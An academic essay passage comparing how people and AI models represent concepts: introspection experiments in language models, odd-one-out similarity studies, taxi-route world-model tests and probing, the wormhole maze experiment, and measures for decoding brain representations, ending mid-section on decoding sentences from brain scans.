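It is hard to tell from what a system says or does whether it represents its own states. *skepticism about introspection in llms* gives the example of a creature trained to call out when it sees red. The creature would make the same call whether it was responding to the red apple in front of it or to a representation of its own experience of red. According to Sprevak and Fallon, the philosopher Patrick Butlin concludes that there is prima facie but inconclusive evidence that language models have higher-order representations.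 His conclusion seems right, because the injection experiments show that some reports depend on internal states, but not that the models represent those states as their own.

Later work at Anthropic identified which part of a concept's representation affects what a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to say a particular word later. The part of a concept vector that lay along these directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and replaced part of the representation of its choice with the corresponding part for another item. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most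 likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest with a change of the same size.

Most of what a model encodes about a concept may thus have little effect on what the model can say about that concept. But the method works with single units of the model's vocabulary, so it can miss concepts that have no single word. In one commentary on this work, Butlin and three co-authors find strong evidence that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but are less sure that these representations form a unified system. A state can also be available for report without the model representing it as its own.

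### Borrowed descriptions and missing records

Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing introspective reports without examining anything. When Claude describes a planted thought as an intrusion, it may be imitating how people write about unwanted thoughts. People also borrow descriptions. Nisbett and Wilson thought that many of our explanations of our own behaviour come from our culture, and the reports of black-and-white dreams may be another example. But a person who learns the word "headache" from others can still use it to report their own headaches, so borrowed words are a problem only if nothing inside the speaker determines when they use them.

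*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, tests this by repeating Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. On simple tasks, the first model predicted itself better than the second could, even after the researchers changed its behaviour, but they did not find this advantage on more complex tasks. Even a limited advantage is more than Nisbett and Wilson found in people, although their participants had to explain their behaviour rather than predict it, and had no training in doing so. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cautions that such training may create the ability that researchers want to detect.

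The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) say a model introspects in a minimal sense if it correctly infers its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They do not count a model's account of how it wrote a piece of fiction. Lindsey's stricter definition excludes anything a model could work out by reading its own output. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, goes further and argues that a system can represent its own mental states, and use them to guide its behaviour, without genuinely introspecting.

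Researchers can check a model's reports far more thoroughly than a person's. Lindsey knew which concept he had planted in the model and could repeat a trial from the same starting state. Nisbett and Wilson could control only what people saw and heard, and had to estimate its influence from group averages. If a person says "I carried the one", no record of their brain activity is detailed enough to confirm it. Some errors that seem peculiar to models may therefore also occur in people, where we can't yet detect them.

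This makes it difficult to use self-reports to show that people and models differ. A critic who cites Claude's false account of how it adds numbers needs evidence that people would describe equally fast and automatic processes more accurately, and Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that they might not. The injection experiments don't establish a similarity either. Dehaene and colleagues write that neuroscientists cannot yet swap one conscious thought for another, so there is no human success rate to compare with Claude's 20%.

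## Behavioural experiments on concepts and mental maps

For everyday concepts, unlike planted thoughts, researchers have plenty of human data to compare with a model's answers. Thousands of people have picked the odd one out of three objects, and researchers now give networks the same task.

### From choices to dimensions

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes how researchers began collecting similarity judgements from online workers. The workers saw photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and chose the one least similar to the other two. How similar two objects seem can depend on the third. Someone might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but leave the tomato out if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

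The collection now has 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). These choices cover less than half a per cent of the roughly one billion possible trios, so researchers fit a statistical model to predict the rest.

The model gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and none of them is negative. To find the similarity s between two objects, it multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that people will pair objects i and j, and so leave out k, is

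exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

Suppose the dimensions are food, drink and furniture. A tomato scores (2, 0, 0), milk (1, 1.5, 0), wine (0.5, 2, 0) and a table (0, 0, 2). The similarity between tomato and milk is 2, and the table's similarity to either is 0, so the model predicts that 79% of people will leave out the table. If wine replaces the table, the scores for tomato and milk stay the same, but milk and wine have a similarity of 3.5, so the model predicts that 77% will leave out the tomato.

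An algorithm derives the dimensions from people's choices. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make those choices as probable as possible. It also pushes small numbers towards zero and drops any dimension that matters for hardly any objects. Only then do researchers look at the objects that score highest on each remaining dimension and give it a name, such as "food-related" or "round".

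The dimensions these names describe depend partly on the method. If we treated each object's list of numbers as an arrow and rotated all the arrows together, the numbers would change but every similarity, and so every predicted choice, would stay the same. The algorithm settles on particular dimensions because researchers rule out negative numbers and prefer zeros. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, defend these restrictions on the grounds that a few properties are usually enough to characterise an object. This is a plausible assumption about people, but it isn't inferred from their choices.

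### How models choose

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as the text-only ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Both are now several generations old. The models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain activity. They conclude that the models' representations are not identical to ours but share "fundamental similarities" with them. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reports that models that accept images made choices more like people's.

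People often disagree about the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from this disagreement that no model could predict more than about 67.7% of individual choices. Guessing would get 33.3% right, so a model that scores 60% has covered more than three-quarters of the range between guessing and the maximum. The representations the paper extracted from language models scored below this maximum.

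Mahner and colleagues found larger differences when they applied the method to VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they calculated its choices from the activations of its next-to-last layer, counting the two most similar images in each trio as the pair it chose. From 20 million such choices, they derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from the human data.

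The similar totals mean little, because they depend partly on the rule for dropping dimensions. What the dimensions stand for is more informative. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classed most of the human ones as about meaning, such as "food-related". They more often classed the network's dimensions as visual, such as "green", or as a mixture of the two. Similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 across the two systems, and the correlation between the best-matched dimensions reached 0.80. But even closely matched dimensions differed in detail. Some animals scored very low on the network's nearest equivalent to the human "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals.

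Mahner and colleagues also removed the dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable share of trios, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different dimensions.

This comparison is not entirely fair to the network, because people judged how similar objects were, whereas the network had learned only to label photographs. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might also rely mainly on visual information when they recognise an object, in which case some of the difference comes from the tasks rather than the systems. Researchers can give newer models the similarity task directly. For example, a prompt in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) contains three images and instructions to ignore the backgrounds and pick the odd one out.

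A network can match human judgements poorly and still contain much of the relevant information. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the size and design of vision networks had almost no effect on how well they matched human choices, while training data and training task mattered much more. A linear transformation learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved the match with two other sets. Such a transformation can only rescale and mix what is already in the activations, so the networks must have had much of the information but weighted it differently.

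In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements and used it to retrain other vision models. The retrained models agreed better with people and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. But if developers have trained a network to make the choices people make, we can't treat those choices as evidence that it developed a human-like representation by itself.

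### Smelling a flower

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked at separate properties of concepts instead of overall similarity. The study used existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting something is, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with different parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words.

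Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's ratings did. They found no evidence that the model's match was worse in 16 of 28 comparisons between a model and people on the seven non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for actions. All six sensory and action cases involved GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Their advantage over text-only models from the same companies tended to be greatest on scales related to vision, which suggests that a lack of sensory input explains part of the gap. But the companies have disclosed little about how they trained these models, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

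The ratings also measure only indirectly what a concept is like for the model. In their example prompt, Xu and colleagues ask how exciting "human beings think" each word is. A model that knows what excites people can answer correctly even if nothing in it plays the role that excitement plays in us.

### Different people, different penguins

All these studies compare models with "human" concepts, as if everyone had the same ones. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people share concepts, using 1,799 participants. Each participant received one animal or US politician and judged which of two others was more similar to it, for example whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to a finch. There were 36 such questions, and each appeared twice.

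People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. To estimate how many versions of each concept there were, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers. It favours few groups, but adds another when people differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain. With up to about 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They estimated that the wider population has up to about 50 versions of a concept, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The estimated chance that two random people share a concept ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

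Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged only 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. The 33% can't be a simple share of matching answers, because when everyone chooses between the same two options, random pairs of people must agree about half the time or more, even if opinion is evenly divided. The 50% therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the 88%.

The participants were mostly unaware of these differences. When they guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer, they usually said about two-thirds, almost regardless of the true number. Most participants with rare answers still believed they were in the majority.

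Different answers don't always imply different concepts. One person may group penguins with whales because both live in the sea, and another may group them with chickens because both are birds, even though each knows both facts. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. They agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues found about as many groups as in the first experiment, but they concede that people may have disagreed about what words such as "interesting" mean rather than about the thing described. People do differ in stable ways that an average hides, though it would be too strong to say that there are ten concepts of a penguin.

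### An average that fits nobody

Suppose half of a group judges similarity by ancestry and rates a penguin's similarity to a chicken as 9 out of 10 and to a whale as 3. The other half judges by habitat and gives the opposite ratings. Both average ratings are 6, although nobody in the group thinks the penguin is equally similar to both animals. Marti and colleagues trace this problem to the psychologists Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick, who pointed out in 1963 that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant.

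The odd-one-out data are open to this objection. The 12,340 participants made about 380 choices each, but scoring 1,854 objects on 68 dimensions takes more than 126,000 numbers. One person's choices are too few to determine all those numbers, so the 68 dimensions describe the participants as a group. Most people may use nearly all of the dimensions, or different groups may use different ones. We would need many more choices from each person to find out.

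A model that gives the most common answer can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 70% of people pick the table as the odd one out in a trio, 20% the milk and 10% the tomato. Two random people will agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), but a model that always picks the table will agree with a random person 70% of the time. This may be why GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched one another. GPT-4 learned from text by a great many people, so it may simply give typical answers.

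### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Researchers have also used behaviour to judge whether a system has a coherent mental map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "NW". Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and some from random routes. Given new starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time.

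Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can do well on such tests without representing the map. They imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that keeps no record of the board and chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore designed a stricter test, called compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one is also possible after the other. A model with a coherent map should treat the two routes alike, but even the best of the three models failed to do so for about half the positions. The researchers also forced the models to take detours, and tried to draw a map from the routes the random-walk model produced. This map had streets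 that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

### A maze with wormholes

People can have trouble with maps too. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren, Rothman and colleagues had participants walk around a virtual hedge maze in a headset. The maze contained eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase. For about half of the participants, it also contained two invisible "wormholes". Walking through one moved a person 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned them by 90 degrees, with no visible jump. Any flat map of the maze with wormholes would have paths that cross.

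The participants explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from a home position to each object. They learned the wormhole maze about as quickly as other participants learned an ordinary one. When ten of them had to walk from one object to another along the paths, they never went to the wrong object, and they used the shorter route through a wormhole in 84% of the relevant trials.

Another ten people walked to an object. The hedges then vanished, and they had to walk straight to where they remembered a second object being. Their direction was off by an average of 37 degrees, close to the 45 degrees that Warren and colleagues expected if people relied on the path through the wormhole. In the ordinary maze, the average error was 4 degrees. Someone could therefore walk correctly from home to the cactus, but head for a point several metres from it when they started from the bookcase.

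None of these participants mentioned anything odd about the maze's layout when the researchers asked for their impressions. In a second experiment, only one of 11 people did, describing "wrinkles" in the environment.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people don't store a single consistent map. They think people remember a "labelled graph", a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction. They reject the idea that people have a flat but distorted map, because each object can have only one location on such a map. *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments* (Glennerster, 2020) likewise found that a model without a consistent map best explained where people pointed in a virtual environment with wormholes. The question remains open because other researchers have since fitted a distorted flat map to the hedge maze data.

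### Did people fail the same test?

Warren's experiment shows that people don't check whether their surroundings fit on a flat map. It doesn't show that they form incoherent maps of ordinary places, so we can still hold incoherence against the taxi models. Warren's participants learned about an impossible maze, and their shortcuts were faithful to what they had experienced there, whereas the models learned about a real city and produced routes that were impossible in it.

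The two experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge. The compression and detour tests depend on how the streets connect, which a labelled graph records. A person could have every distance and angle in the graph wrong and still pass both tests. The closest equivalent in the maze was walking between objects along the paths, which people did without error. Their shortcuts showed inconsistencies in distances and angles, but Vafa and colleagues did not directly test the models on these.

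The parallel is closest for the drawing of Manhattan. If we drew the routes people walked in the wormhole maze on a flat map, keeping the directions they walked in, we would also get impossible crossings, although every route was correct for that maze. So a tangled drawing doesn't prove that a system lacks a usable network of places. Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This shows that the model's mistakes weren't just random, but they could still have had a cause other than a bad map.

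The participants also had to learn only eight objects, compared with the models' 4,580 intersections. Even so, 13 of the 52 people who tried the first experiment didn't learn the maze well enough, and Warren and colleagues left them out of the results. People had the advantage of seeing and walking through the maze, while the models had only lists of directions, though up to 91 million of them.

A fairer comparison would give people and networks the same task. Researchers could train a network on walks through the wormhole maze, or teach people a small town through lists of turns and then test them for compression. We don't know how well people would do.

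### A map that the tests missed

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the model trained on random wanderings. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. They could also usually work out from the activations which intersection a street led to.

The model used this map. When researchers altered its activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its goal, the model produced the correct turn from the new position in 93% of 200 tests. When they inserted random intersections instead, it did so in 8%.

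The model made mistakes mainly because it failed to track its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the true position is weak, another intersection can interfere with it. This tended to happen late in a long ride when the destination was still far away, which was very rare in training.

This changes how we should interpret the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the test. For every pair, the activations showed that the model had located the taxi at the correct intersection after both routes. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the taxi's position throughout the ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1, so this change did not remove all the errors.

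Vafa's conclusion holds up much better for the other two models, as the last column of the table shows.

| Routes used in training | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours | Compression score | Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 0% | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 0% | 0.05 | 17.1% |
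| Random wanderings | 99% | 74% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The behavioural tests thus correctly ranked the random-walk model above the others, but they made its map look much worse than it was. We would be slower to conclude that a person had a poor mental map. If someone leaves an underground station by an unfamiliar exit and walks the wrong way, we assume they are confused about where they are, not that they have no idea how the city is laid out.

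### Double standards and easy credit

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people often judge machines against an inflated picture of human performance, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic might complain that a model's concept of a penguin varies with the question, without checking how much people's answers vary.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone adds that a system may fail a test because of the conditions rather than because of what it knows, so researchers should test people and machines under conditions that are as similar as possible. For example, networks sometimes confidently label images that look meaningless to people. This apparent difference in how they see may come partly from the task, because the network has to choose a label, while people are normally free to say that the image shows nothing. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose a label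 too, people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make a similar case about language models. They warn against assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, and against dismissing a method that works just because people don't use it. A study by the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen illustrates the risk of testing people and models under unequal conditions. In earlier work on sentences with nested clauses, people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a few examples first, they did at least as well as people.

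These arguments are strongest when the dispute is about ability. If we want to know whether a network can tell animals from other things, it doesn't matter that it relies more on shape and colour than we do. But if someone claims that the network has the *same* representation as people, this difference in method is relevant evidence, and citing it isn't a double standard.

We could also make the opposite mistake and give models too much credit when their answers match ours. The Connect 4 program makes legal moves without any information about the board, and VGG-16 often agrees with people for different reasons. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21 because it often treated two sets of clues differently when they allowed the same seating arrangements. The discovery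 of the taxi model's map is a reason to be careful about what we infer from this low score, but the perfect score on the puzzles doesn't show that GPT-4 kept track of the arrangements either.

Testing the same concepts in several ways can keep researchers from overestimating how closely a model matches people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used lists of features, comparisons of three items and ratings of pairs. It concluded that people's concepts had much the same structure in every task, while those of the language models of the time did not. The similarities derived from a model's three-way comparisons accounted for 80% of the variation in those derived from people's three-way comparisons, but only 69% of the variation in people's ratings of pairs. A researcher who had used only three-way comparisons would have overestimated the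 match, though 69% is still considerable.

We seldom apply such checks to each other. The participants who assumed that two-thirds of people would agree with them were also too quick to credit others with the same concept because they used the same word.

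## Reading representations from brain recordings and network activations

Beckmann and colleagues used *probes* to find the street map inside the taxi model. Probes are statistical models that learn to predict a property from a network's activations. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call the model a *decoder*. Suppose a scanner records activity at thousands of points in a person's brain while the person looks at 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of wolves. A researcher gives the decoder 150 of the recordings with the correct labels, and it finds a weight for each point so that the weighted total of the activity is usually higher for wolves than for dogs. The researcher then tests it on the other 50. If it labels 40 correctly, when guessing would get about 25, the recordings contain information that distinguishes the wolf pictures from the dog pictures.

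The information may not be about wolves. If most of the wolves were standing in snow, the decoder might rely on the brightness of the background. Even if the information is about wolves, the researcher's decoder, which is not part of the person's brain, may be the only thing that uses it.

Neural activity can carry information without the brain area using it in the way a decoder suggests, as the retina shows. All the information the visual cortex receives from a photograph passes through the retina, and a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that information about the photograph cannot increase along the way. The retina therefore carries at least as much information about whether a picture shows a wolf as any later visual area does, yet nobody would say that the retina recognises wolves. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation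 in neuroscience*, note that sophisticated decoders can read an object's category from early visual areas too. Later areas arrange the information differently. For example, groups of cells in the inferotemporal cortex respond to an object's category and much less to its orientation.

A decoder's failure is also hard to interpret, because the decoder may have had too few recordings to learn from or been too simple to find the pattern. Its score therefore sets only a lower limit on how much information the brain activity contains. A probe can use every activation in a network, while each point in a brain scan averages over a great many neurons. If a probe identified wolves more accurately than a brain decoder did, the scanner's coarser measurements might explain the gap, rather than any difference between how people and machines represent wolves.

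### Four kinds of evidence

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for neural representations into four kinds, which they call sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In their main example, a participant looks at apples while researchers record brain activity, and then decides whether to eat each one. The researchers suspect that a neural response, r, represents an apple's ripeness, s. They also have to consider the apple's other features, n, such as colour.

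The formulas for the first three kinds use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of s is H(s) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values of s and p is the probability of each. If an apple is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, H(s) is 1 bit. H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about ripeness that remains once we know the neural response. The difference, I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r), is the *mutual information* between ripeness and the response.

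- Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of our uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. At 1, we could infer ripeness without error.
- Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's own variation that ripeness accounts for.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). Among apples that are equally ripe, it is 1 if colour makes no difference to the response and 0 if colour accounts for all the variation that is left.

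Decoders, which infer the stimulus from the response, measure sensitivity. Specificity calls for an *encoding model*, which predicts the response from the stimulus.

Pohl and colleagues imagine a variety of apple whose red fruit tends to be ripe. Suppose there are 50 ripe and 50 unripe apples, that 45 of the ripe ones and 5 of the unripe ones are red, and that the rest are green. A cell fires if and only if the apple is red. A decoder that classifies an apple as ripe when the cell fires, and as unripe otherwise, is right about 45 of the 50 red apples and 45 of the 50 green ones, or 90% overall. Knowing whether the cell fired changes the odds from even to 9 to 1 and reduces our uncertainty about ripeness from 1 bit to 0.47, so the cell's sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53 bits.

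Once we hold colour fixed, the cell's firing is no longer related to ripeness, so these figures are weaker evidence that it represents ripeness than they look. The cell fires at all 50 red apples, so it can't help us pick out the 5 that are unripe. Its sensitivity to ripeness among apples of one colour, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), is 0. Its invariance to colour is also 0, because colour explains all the variation in its response to ripe apples. It fires at the 45 red ones and not at the 5 green ones.

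Compare a second cell that responds to ripeness itself but gets it wrong one time in ten, equally often for red and green apples.

| | Cell that responds to colour | Cell that responds to ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| Apples decoded correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed | 0 | 0.45 |
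| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |

Someone who reported only decoding accuracy could not tell the two cells apart.

Sensitivity and specificity are equal here only because H(s) and H(r) are both 1 bit. Suppose the colour cell had two firing rates for red apples and two others for green ones, and the rate within each pair was random. We could decode ripeness just as well, so sensitivity would stay at 0.53. But H(r) would double to 2 bits, so specificity would fall to 0.27.

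Researchers can control only for features they have thought of. Ripe apples are also softer and smell different, and a cell that passes the test when colour is controlled may fail it when smell is controlled. Studies of number have faced the same problem. A larger group of dots usually covers more area, so experimenters have had to hold area and density fixed. The method cannot separate features that always occur together, as flies and food nearly do for the frog. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, H(s|n) would be zero and the formula for sensitivity with colour held fixed would be undefined.

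Low sensitivity doesn't rule out representation either. Pohl and colleagues mention people who are bad at telling trees apart. Such a person may still represent a tree as a beech, even though their frequent mistakes lower that state's sensitivity to the species of tree.

### Whether the brain uses the information

*Functionality* has no such formula, because it depends on cause and effect. A response is functional if later processes get their information about ripeness from it. Pohl and colleagues describe two brain areas that decoding could wrongly suggest are functional. One might receive activity that spills over from a neighbouring area and has no further effect, while the other might only monitor the participant's own behaviour. Both would carry information about ripeness and help predict whether the participant ate the apple, but neither would contribute to the decision.

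Recordings can give some evidence of functionality if researchers keep the stimulus the same and check whether behaviour varies with the recorded activity. In a 1998 experiment, monkeys watched a flat projection of a transparent, rotating cylinder, which seems to turn first one way and then the other although the display doesn't change. Activity in brain area MT predicted which direction the monkeys reported. Because the display stayed the same, it can't explain why activity and reports varied together. But another, unrecorded area might have driven both. Pohl and colleagues accept that no amount of observation can exclude this, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the activity directly.

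Research on the fusiform face area, which featured in Favela and Machery's survey, shows how much work each kind of evidence takes. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues reported that this area was more active when people saw faces than when they saw other things, such as houses. As Pohl and colleagues point out, this established that the area carries some information about faces, but not how much. Other findings suggest that the area is invariant to viewpoint, because it responds to a face from the front or the side, and that it is specific to faces, because it doesn't respond to houses. But both conclusions depend on tests that failed to detect a difference, and a more sensitive test might detect one.

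Researchers often analyze each point of the brain separately, or average the activity across a whole area. An area's average could be the same for a house and a chair even if the pattern of activity within it differed, and a decoder that used the whole pattern could then tell them apart. James Haxby and his colleagues argued in 2001 that the brain's representations of faces and objects are spread out and overlap. If so, an area that appears specialized for faces is less specific to them than its average activity suggests.

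"The area represents faces" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the area signals whether a face is present, or whose face it is. If the area signalled only that a face was present, its sensitivity to the presence of a face would be 1, but its sensitivity to whose face it was would be 0. Pohl and colleagues treat this area as a classic case and say that researchers have studied all four kinds of evidence for it. Even so, someone who says that a network and a person both "represent faces" still has to specify which meaning they intend.

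### Representations or links in a chain?

Suppose a cell passes every test. It carries information about ripeness, responds to little else, does not respond to colour, and leads the participant to eat the apple. John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey argue that this is still not enough to call it a representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon, the two think we could explain and predict just as much by calling the cell a "causal mediator", a link in the chain from the apple to the hand. They want a higher standard of evidence, which might require showing how higher-level computations "consume" the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that criticises Pohl and colleagues, similarly accepts representations at higher levels of analysis but finds no compelling evidence that neural states serve as representations.

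This is a strong objection to using the four tests as a definition. The muscle sensors in Krakauer's example of the stretch reflex would do well on all four, since they track how far the muscle has stretched, respond to little else and make the muscle contract. Yet researchers rarely call their signals representations. Pohl and colleagues can reply that they wanted to make explicit what neuroscientists already count as evidence of representation, not to define the term.

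The higher standard is harder to specify. A sensor in a reflex has one effect, whereas a person who judges an apple ripe may eat it, describe it or save it for a friend, depending on what else they want and believe. Evidence that the same state contributes to all these actions would distinguish it from a simple trigger. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Zina Ward similarly argues that a motor command is a representation, and not just a trigger, if it can bring about its outcome without being tied to one specific behaviour.

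Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, defends representations differently, though not in reply to Krakauer and Ramsey. He argues that we can infer them from behaviour by *abduction*, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner distrusted such inferences because he thought psychologists always found exactly the properties they needed in ideas nobody could observe. Aizawa answers that respected scientists also reason this way, such as Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who won a Nobel Prize for their work on nerve impulses.

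His main psychological example is the cognitive map. In 1948, Edward Tolman inferred from how rats found their way through mazes that they had such maps. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded the activity of what researchers later called place cells. These recordings supported Tolman's inference with a kind of evidence he did not have.

This is a good answer to Skinner, but a weaker one to Krakauer and Ramsey, who don't deny that there are representations at some level. Anderson's argument that behaviour fits several combinations of representation and process also applies here. Tolman could infer that rats had something like a map, but not its format, and place cells have not settled the dispute over format. Aizawa says that philosophers still have no theory of how scientists combine behavioural results with recordings from cells, and suggests that inferring a representation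 from a correlation may itself be abductive.

### Which brain state is the vehicle?

An inference like Tolman's also leaves open which physical state carries the content. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* discusses *engrams*, the lasting brain changes that store a memory and allow someone to recall it. Some neuroscientists look for the engram in molecules, others in synapses (the connections between neurons), and others in groups of cells.

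Mace distinguishes two problems. First, researchers don't know where a given vehicle begins and ends. They can make recently active neurons glow green and treat those cells as the engram, but if a second experiment labels a few more, it is unclear whether they have found the same vehicle more accurately or a different one. Second, researchers have to choose between rival candidates for the vehicle. Switching off a group of cells also affects their synapses and the molecules inside them, so the loss of a memory doesn't show whether the cells, the synapses or the molecules held it.

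The same doubts arise about the firing of a single neuron. Suppose it fires ten times at regular intervals in one second, then ten times in two quick bursts in the next. The neuron has been in the same state twice if the vehicle is the firing rate, but in two different states if the vehicle is the exact timing.

Researchers would like to show that a vehicle is real by finding it again on another day, in other brains and with other instruments. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that they find it again by ignoring detail, for example by averaging over many cells or smoothing the timing of spikes. She considers this good scientific practice but doesn't think it shows that the vehicles are real. Her argument matters because Shea and Egan, who disagree about content, both treat the vehicles as real.

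Something can be real without having exact boundaries, as mountains are. Mace accepts this, but objects that neuroscientists have no principled way to make the boundaries more exact, so they set them by convention or by what an instrument can detect. She also describes this as a gap in our knowledge. There may be a fact about which state is the vehicle, but current methods don't reveal it.

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, doubts that each content has its own part of the brain. Many neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, have "mixed selectivity", which means they respond to several features at once. For example, one cell might fire 10 times a second, plus 4 if an apple is ripe and 4 more if it is red. A second cell might also start at 10 and add 4 for ripeness, but subtract 4 for redness. If the first cell fires 14 times a second, it could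 be responding to a ripe green apple or an unripe red one. But you can tell from the sum of the two rates whether the apple is ripe (28) or unripe (20), and from the difference whether it is red (8) or green (0).

Together, the two cells carry ripeness and colour separately, though neither cell does so alone. Burnston concludes from real data of this kind that the vehicles are patterns across a population of cells, and that we can distinguish them by how different features affect the population's activity. This supports a limited realism about vehicles. It also gives researchers more freedom, because they can add the two cells' rates whether or not any other part of the brain does.

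### From brain activity to sentences

Decoders can now produce whole sentences. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, scanned six people while they watched short videos and while they later recalled them. A language model converted 20 captions of each video, written by other people, into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. For each participant, Horikawa trained a decoder to predict these numbers from brain activity. Each prediction was a weighted sum of the activity at different points in the brain, which limited how much structure the decoder could add.

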